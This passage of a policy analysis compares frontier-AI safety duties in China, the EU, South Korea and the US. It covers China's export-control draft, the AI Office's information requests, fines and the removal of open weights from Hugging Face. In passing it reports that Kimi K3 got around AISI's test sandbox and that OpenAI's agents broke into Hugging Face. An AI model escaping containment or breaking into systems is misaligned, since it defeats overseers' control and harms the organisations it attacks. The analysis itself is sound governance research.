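| Assess and reduce systemic risks | None | No |
| Report serious incidents | Report illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents | Partly |
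| Protect the model against theft | General cybersecurity law | Partly |

China has no binding requirement for developers to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities or to reduce the risks found, the two duties that bear most directly on catastrophic risk. Since November 2025, however, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's network might therefore have to report it, but a company whose model escaped a test environment without causing damage probably would not.

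Chinese experts know about these gaps. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the spread of open-source models. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), specialists from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei worked on it. The framework includes a risk-grading scheme that regulators of particular industries are supposed to adapt. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Mills reported that a third version, covering AI agents as well as open-source models, followed in September 2026.

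Agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may become the first area with binding duties. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said would be the world's first.

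Other state work is broader. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Such a benchmark would place some burden on developers, but it would not replace the EU's evaluation for systemic risk unless it also tested for dangerous abilities.

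### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers could do this work without a legal duty, as several American companies did before 2026. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy in December 2025, and none of them was Chinese. The twelve included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so being based outside the United States does not explain why no Chinese company was among them.

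The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded eight companies the same month. It collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, organised them into 35 indicators in six areas, and asked a panel of outside experts to assign grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, C+. Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D, as did two American companies, Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received a D−. The method rewards publication, so a company gets little credit for what it files privately with a regulator. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because the state already regulates them.

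Some Chinese institutions publish tests for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI, then tested Chinese and foreign models against it for risks including hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. For each risk, the researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. They found no model over a red line, and none over the yellow line for hacking, but could not rule out that most models were over the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The hacking result is now out of date, since Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack a year later.

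DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found it much better with an external filter that checks questions and answers. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without that filter running. The model cards released with Chinese open-weight models usually give benchmark scores, licence terms and instructions for running the model, with less about how it might help criminals.

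Foreign governments have filled part of the gap by testing Chinese models after release, which can expose problems that the developer did not report. Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or isolated test environment, that AISI had set up for it in August 2026, according to The Standard. American models have done the same, so the incident is weak evidence about Chinese models in particular. But an EU or Californian developer may have to report a serious incident, while Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, has no clear equivalent duty in China.

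### Beijing's plans to restrict exports

The Chinese government may soon limit what its developers can publish. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The talks covered open and closed models, including some not yet released.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export-control list. The ministries would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report. A second tier of models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the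 licence requirement would cover weights as well as private material such as source code and training methods. A model falls into this tier if it meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to meet the first test. The largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. If the estimates are right, the American state laws covered no Chinese developer on account of a released model, while a few models were above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, met the parameter test. The ministries probably chose that test because Chinese laboratories often build very large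 models that can stay below 10^26 operations.

The restrictions would leave much of Chinese developers' foreign business unaffected. Overseas customers could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. However, running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft excludes open-source technology already in the public domain, and the ministries promise streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

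The size of the lead depends heavily on how automatic those licences turn out to be. In the earlier example, a three-month American delay cut a four-month lead to one month. If the ministries took six weeks to approve each set of weights, d would be a month and a half and the lead would be two and a half months. If they approved weights at once, d would be zero and the lead would stay at one month. ChinaTalk notes that companies had a reason to publish large models before the rules became final, so the draft may have sped up some releases.

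An export licence also has different criteria from a frontier mandate. The commerce ministry mentions attacks on critical infrastructure and human control of AI, but it is also protecting commercial technology, so an official could block a harmless model that held trade secrets or approve a dangerous one that held none. Still, the ministries could stop a company from publishing weights, a power that California's law does not give its officials.

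The draft would make it harder for a Chinese company to avoid these rules by moving abroad. Interim registration requirements, which took effect on the day of publication, already cover transfers that put Chinese technology under foreign ownership or control. ChinaTalk connects them to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Beijing reversed the sale. A source told Reuters that China expected to adopt the full draft by the end of 2026.

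### Duties in other countries

A developer from China or the United States also has customers in Brazil, India, Japan and many other countries, whose rules could narrow its advantage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. It records every provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and notes where a complete search found none.

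| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four areas | 11 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | 15 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that require a model developer, by binding law, to evaluate its model | 0 |

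Most governments have addressed AI risk assessment without requiring much of developers. Nearly half of the risk-assessment provisions assign the assessment to a public authority, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea have binding risk-assessment duties in force for AI providers across the whole economy. South Korea also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil had drafted mandatory duties for providers but not enacted them when the study closed.

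These counts describe what governments have written down, and Schwab and colleagues did not examine whether anyone complies. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU comes out as the most complete. The twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the world.

EU duties could still influence what developers do in these countries, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One side argues that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans, so the rest of the world gains little. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and that companies would extend them to other markets to avoid the cost of separate regional versions. This effect would be weaker for Chinese laboratories,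 since no major one was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code.

### Voluntary commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Four more joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, none of the three Chinese signatories had published such a framework ten months after the deadline.

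Some Western signatories have also done less than they promised. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate commitments on safety teams, testing before release and transparency through a domestic industry alliance. No government can fine a company for breaking either set of commitments.

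The White House accord of September 2026 does even less to close the gap with foreign rivals. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, are all American. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Honouring it would raise the companies' costs but not those of Chinese laboratories.

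Schwab and colleagues found that the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding treaty on AI, has no provisions specifically for general-purpose models.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments set up an AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China's commerce ministry counts a discussion in those talks as the dialogue's first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But the American side described the session due in November as the first, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. At their summit in Washington later in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

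On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they were establishing a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could make it easier for China to adopt similar rules later, but it does not require any developer to test its models.

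The incident channel might create duties indirectly. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A Chinese reporting law written for this purpose would fill one of the gaps in the comparison with the EU.

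Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

### Whether China would accept matching duties

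The Chinese government has its own reasons to regulate frontier models. The state security minister warned in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and a senior CAC official called for vigilance over models that escape test environments. Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China will have to face the fact that some models become dangerous. The October draft suggests that officials may accept some commercial cost to control dangerous models.

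China would also start with much of the necessary machinery. The CAC already reviews public services before launch, so it could add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge without creating a new regulator. The export draft's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as California's, and the commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice.

One argument against expecting matching duties is that China would gain less from them than the United States. If both countries made their laboratories wait three months before release, E and d in the earlier formula would both be 3, and an American lead of four months would stay at four months. A Chinese laboratory would give up the chance to catch up and gain only a lower risk of accidents. Chinese state media have made a cruder version of this argument. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer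 version of the Reuters report, quotes a China Daily editorial that called American proposals to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and had no interest in opening up its technology while it was ahead, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the US lead over China at a year or more, though most measurements put it at four to eight months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

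Binding Chinese duties on frontier risk look more likely to come from domestic law than from an agreement with Washington. The best current candidate is the mandatory standard for agents. If it applies only to services offered in China, as the 2023 measures do, it will make Chinese users safer but leave Chinese developers' advantage abroad almost intact. A rule that applied when a developer releases a model, wherever its users are, would reduce that advantage, and the export-control draft shows that Chinese ministries are willing to regulate model releases.

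## Enforcing the rules against a company with no local office

Chinese law leaves most frontier risks to a laboratory's own judgement, so the AI Act's effect on a Chinese developer depends on whether the European Commission can enforce it in a country where it has no officers or courts. The Commission gained formal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It uses them through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains.

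### From a letter to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission four powers, and each one needs something from the provider.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Ask for documents and explanations by a deadline | An answer |
| 92 | Test the model, itself or through outside experts | Access to the model, and sometimes to source code |
| 93 | Tell the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A provider that carries out the measure |
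| 101 | Fine the provider | Payment, or assets to seize |

The Commission can test a model when the provider's answers are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Testing is easier if the developer has published the weights, because the AI Office can download the model without requesting access.

The measures in Article 93 are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the harshest measures, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

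The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The 7% figure that some reports quote, with its alternative of €35 million, applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as the "nudification" apps that became illegal on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

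The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Three percent of Zhipu's 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or roughly a sixth of its revenue. Alibaba's would be more than $3 billion if the Commission could count the whole group's turnover.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about what happens if a company ignores a request for information. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the company already risks a fine up to the full ceiling, and the wording of Article 101 supports this. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would first send a new request and could fine the company if that also went unanswered. EU competition law is similar in that a company may decline to answer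 a "simple" request for information, but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. A foreign laboratory that ignores the first request should therefore probably expect another before any fine.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and adds that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Mondaq's note gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote that weekend.

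The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other set, about copyright and training data, to developers that had not published the mandatory summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

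Reports differ on how many companies were in each group. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total. In an October interview, Virkkunen said about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Her figures fit The Star's total. The groups may overlap, since Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

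The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, Rhein-Zeitung (2026) reported. She did not name the Chinese companies. They were probably more likely to be in the copyright group, because the Commission had chosen that group from companies that had not engaged with it informally.

Some companies have answered the AI Office's safety questions, and on 9 November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three days earlier the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents their agents had caused and which of those incidents had happened in Europe. She said that formal investigations were possible. By early December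 the Commission had apparently not announced a formal investigation or a fine against any model provider, and it had not said whether the Chinese companies had replied.

The November questions also show how much the Commission depends on developers' help. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It would probably learn even less from a laboratory in Hangzhou with no representative in Europe that filed no reports.

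### If the company ignores the Commission

The Commission first has to deliver its decision. If the provider has appointed an authorised representative, the mandate must let the AI Office write to the representative instead of the provider. A company with no representative is harder to contact, but the Commission can still write to it abroad. In *Continental Can* (1973), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had validly delivered a decision by posting it to a company in New York, because the company had received it and could read it. Failing to appoint a representative where the Act requires one is itself a breach.

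Collecting a fine is much harder. The EU treaties make a Commission fine enforceable in every member state, so bailiffs in Germany or Ireland could collect it from assets there, such as a bank account, a subsidiary's shares, or money that European customers and payment companies owe the provider. No treaty commits China to collect an EU fine. If a laboratory has no assets in the Union, the fine is still valid, but the Commission has nothing to collect it from.

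A representative does not solve this problem. Article 101 provides for fines on providers but does not mention their representatives, so a Viennese firm that handles a Chinese client's letters would not have to pay the client's fine. The firm is liable only for how well it does its own job. If the client breaks the rules, the firm must resign and tell the AI Office why, which leaves the Commission without a contact in the EU.

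Unlike a laboratory such as DeepSeek, the Alibaba group already does business in Europe, including through data centres in Frankfurt. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen model into its industrial software, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But the Commission may have to show that it can collect a fine from one company in the group for a breach by another. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as a single undertaking, while the AI Act places its duties on the "provider", a narrower term.

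Chinese law may also prevent a willing company from answering. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval. The commerce ministry's October draft would also require licences to export some models' source code and training methods, which the AI Office might ask to see during an evaluation. A company could then use these rules as an excuse for not answering. The excuse would be weaker for the training-data summary, which the company can write specifically for publication.

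### Why the market may matter more than the fine

A foreign company has more reason to comply if it earns money in Europe. Let C be the cost of complying, F the fine, q the chance that the Commission can collect it, M the profit the company expects from European customers, and s the chance that refusing will cost it those customers. If the company cares only about money, it complies when:

C < qF + sM

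Suppose the fine is €15 million and the Commission has a 5% chance of collecting it. The company's expected loss from the fine is €750,000. If the company also expects €40 million of profit from Europe and has a 30% chance of losing it, that expected loss is €12 million, sixteen times as much. A laboratory that publishes free weights and sells nothing in Europe has almost no European profit to lose, so it would ignore any duty that cost more than €750,000 to meet.

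The size of s depends on who would carry out an order to withdraw the model. Article 93 measures are addressed to the provider, which can block European users of its own service but may refuse. According to Mondaq, if the provider also runs a chatbot built on its model, the AI Office supervises the chatbot as well. The Office then seems to have the powers of a product-safety authority, which can require internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort in cases of serious risk. Nobody appears to have tried this against an AI service, and it would not affect copies of the weights.

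Business customers might leave before an order took effect. A German bank is unlikely to build on a model that the Commission has publicly declared unlawful, even if the website still works. Individual users may care less, particularly if the service is free.

### DeepSeek and the data-protection authorities

European data-protection authorities faced the same problem in 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the AI Act, covers some companies outside the EU. On 28 January 2025, Italy's authority, the Garante, gave the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot 20 days to say what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

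The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The order probably had little effect on people who had already installed the app or used the website, but it removed the easiest way for new users to find DeepSeek, at almost no cost to the Italian state.

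DeepSeek did not keep to its position on jurisdiction. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek negotiated and offered clearer warnings in Italian, and the authority made those promises binding and closed the case around the end of the year. A warning notice is much cheaper than moving data out of China, which may explain why DeepSeek cooperated in this case but not in the other.

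In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to examine the complaint but did not have to agree with it, and they do not seem to have removed the app. The Commission has since used the same law to ask Google and Apple what they were doing to keep nudification apps out of their stores, on the day the ban on such apps took effect.

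South Korea had more success with DeepSeek than Italy or Berlin. In February 2025 DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law. It then suspended new downloads while the privacy regulator investigated. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data, without their consent, to firms in China and the United States. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and new downloads resumed in late April.

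The cases concern an app that needed the app stores to reach new users, so they are a better guide to enforcing rules against a chatbot than against downloadable model weights. They suggest that DeepSeek's willingness to cooperate depended on what a regulator wanted and what the company could regain by complying. The AI Act's requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary are closer to the AGCM's warning notice, though a summary that revealed the use of pirated books could harm a laboratory far more than a notice would.

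### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a facial-recognition service built on photographs it collected from the internet. Four national authorities fined it for breaking the GDPR.

| Country | Year | Fine | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied |
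| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No objection from the company, and no known payment |

The total is nearly €96 million. Clearview answered the Dutch fine with the argument DeepSeek had used in Italy. It said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and was therefore outside the GDPR. The Dutch authority replied that it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A personal case could matter more to directors than a corporate fine, because they might have to avoid travelling to Europe. Neither step had produced a known penalty by the end of 2025.

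Clearview's case also shows that regulators can act against a foreign company's customers. In 2021 the Swedish data-protection authority fined the country's police about €250,000 for using the service without authorisation, which gave police forces elsewhere reason to avoid it. But Europeans' photographs stayed in the database, so losing the market did not end the conduct that the authorities wanted to stop. In 2022 Clearview settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies in the United States. The Illinois court had power over the New York-based company that the four European authorities lacked.

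A laboratory with paying European customers has more to lose than Clearview, which had little left in Europe. The Chinese-owned marketplace Temu, which has an Irish company and tens of millions of European customers, is a more encouraging comparison for the Commission. The Commission fined it €200 million in May 2026 under the Digital Services Act, and on 26 October accepted its plan to fix some of the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods*. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor must check the result. But the Commission has since made further preliminary findings against Temu, so a company that negotiates may still not comply in full.

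### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a representative in writing and register it with the science ministry. A company counts as large if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, at least 10 billion won of revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

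South Korea's duty to appoint a local representative depends on the size of the company or its audience, while the EU's depends on the type of model and its licence. A Chinese laboratory with a popular free chatbot would need a representative in South Korea even if its model were fully open and below every compute threshold, but it would be exempt in the EU. The Korean rule therefore gives officials a contact at some companies that the AI Act exempts, though it does not cover a developer whose weights Koreans download in large numbers from someone else's site.

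South Korea also treats a representative's breach of its legal duties as a breach by the foreign company. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A large laboratory could pay that and continue without a representative. The rule is most useful with companies that want to stay in the country.

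### What American states can reach

American states face a constitutional limit that the EU does not. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state's courts can normally hear a case against an outside company only if the company deliberately directed its business at that state and the case relates to that business. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British manufacturer had sold metal-shearing machines through an American distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case against the manufacturer, which had aimed its sales at the United States in general rather than at New Jersey. The justices in the majority disagreed on the reasoning, so the exact limit is not entirely clear.

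A Chinese laboratory that uploads weights for the whole world could make the same argument in California, but the argument would be harder for a laboratory that sells subscriptions to Californians. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court that covers California let a resident sue a Canadian payments company there, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. If other courts follow that reasoning, selling online to people in a state may be enough to be sued there.

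When no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, a federal court hearing a claim under federal law can consider the defendant's contacts with the whole country. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the limits on states' jurisdiction do not bind the federal government in the same way. A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore have a firmer jurisdictional basis against foreign laboratories than state laws, provided the laboratories met its size tests.

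Even a state that won its case might gain little. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and the state could collect it only if the company had American assets. Alibaba has American subsidiaries, and its shares trade in New York, but a smaller laboratory may have nothing in the United States except a contract with a cloud company. The law also does not let the attorney general take a model off the market, which is the penalty that would matter most.

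### Where to put a small staff

A company that has signed the EU's code of practice can reasonably complain if the Commission does nothing about competitors that have not. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents and received more questions. A laboratory that reports nothing gives the AI Office less to ask about, so weak enforcement abroad would benefit companies that don't report incidents. The Chinese developers missing from the code's first list of signatories also did not sign the separate voluntary code on labelling AI content, which about 190 organisations signed, 虎嗅网 reports. The Commission must therefore check these companies one by one, which takes more work.

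Enforcing only against American companies would also be politically awkward. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law. A decision against a Chinese laboratory would help the Commission show that it applies the same rules to everyone.

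Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for the use of these powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A Commission official gave a total of 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. If those two teams did nothing else, they could assign two or three people to each of 30 companies, or about seven to each of ten. Fortune described 38 additional staff who would monitor companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed those posts, and they depend on the 2027 budget. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

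Touzet's approach is more convincing where the danger is greatest. American models led AISI's hacking tests in July, and incidents at their developers have already harmed other companies. But a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights six months later cannot take them back, so the AI Office would have to contact it before release. If the office waited until a Chinese model led the rankings, it would have no time to do so.

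The two approaches disagree less about the few Chinese laboratories whose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations. These companies have capable models and bear the full systemic-risk duties, and the Commission can already gather evidence about them by downloading and testing their weights. It could begin with one that sells access to European businesses, since that company has European revenue to lose, and take a formal decision on a duty that is easy to verify, such as appointing a representative. Pursuing small foreign developers for missing copyright summaries could wait, though their European competitors would have some reason to feel unfairly treated.

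## Acting on weights that anyone can already download

Suppose the European Commission orders Zhipu to withdraw GLM-5.3 and Zhipu complies. The Commission has not announced such an order, but GLM-5.3 is a useful example because it is unusually good at hacking and many people have already copied and modified it.

Zhipu published the weights on 25 August 2026 in two sizes. The main model has 753.3 billion parameters and the smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 321.3 billion, according to *GLM-5.3*, a note by the Italian IT company noze. On 2 September Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of the main model and 441,348 of Flash. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Hugging Face's data record for the main model, listed 442,064 downloads in a copy from 8 September. That jump is too large to be six days of growth, and the counter is a rough measure anyway. It counts requests for a model's files over the past month, so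 a company whose servers fetch the files every night is counted many times, and a copy that someone passes to a colleague is not counted.

### The developer's own page

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including stopping a provider from making a model available. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Before it fines a provider, however, it must give the provider at least 21 days to reply to its findings.

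Zhipu could delete its Hugging Face pages within minutes, but an order issued on 2 September would have come after more than half a million recorded downloads.

Zhipu's licences affect how easily the Commission could deliver the order. The licence for the main model allows almost any use, but a company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review by Zhipu. Because of this clause, the main model probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, so Zhipu would need a representative in Europe for it. Flash has the very permissive MIT licence, and Zhipu would need no representative for it if it is below the systemic-risk threshold, even though people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the main model.

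Deleting the page also leaves the licences in place. Both let anyone copy and redistribute the weights, and lawyers generally treat such permission as permanent. A company can usually get its files removed from other people's pages by sending a copyright notice, but Zhipu gave up that option by letting everyone share the weights.

### Hugging Face and ModelScope

The Commission could also ask Hugging Face to remove the files. It cannot order this under the AI Act, because a repository's operator is not the model's provider. The Digital Services Act (DSA) may offer another route. Hosting companies must let people report illegal content, and uploaders can challenge a removal, as Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) explains. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful activity, so a regulator could argue that it covers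 weights offered in breach of the AI Act. Berlin's data-protection commissioner made a similar argument about DeepSeek's app, apparently without success.

The argument is much easier to make when the content is plainly illegal. In July the Commission was examining claims that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making sexual images of children and non-consenting adults (Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The argument is harder to make for a general model that writes good code and can also find security flaws.

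Hugging Face could agree to a request to remove GLM-5.3. Its content policy lets it remove or disable access to user uploads, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. If it removed the model only for European visitors, they could still reach the files through a connection in another country. A worldwide removal would work better, and the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) that EU law does not prevent national courts from ordering one. But a worldwide removal would also cause a dispute with Washington. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), an interim staff report under a Republican majority, treats European content rules as censorship of Americans. The committee has subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments.

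American officials have less power over the repository than European officials do. None of the state frontier laws lets them order a host to delete a model, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil claims over what their users upload. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, provides for emergency orders that would bind people who knowingly act together with the developer. Those orders might cover a repository that kept distributing a suspended model after a warning.

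Hugging Face matters here because a large part of the world's open models pass through it. Its users had shared at least 3 million models by September, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in August (Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*). Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia might be easier to influence than the current owners, since it needs American export licences for some of its chips. But it also sells chips to people who run open models, which gives it a reason to keep those models available.

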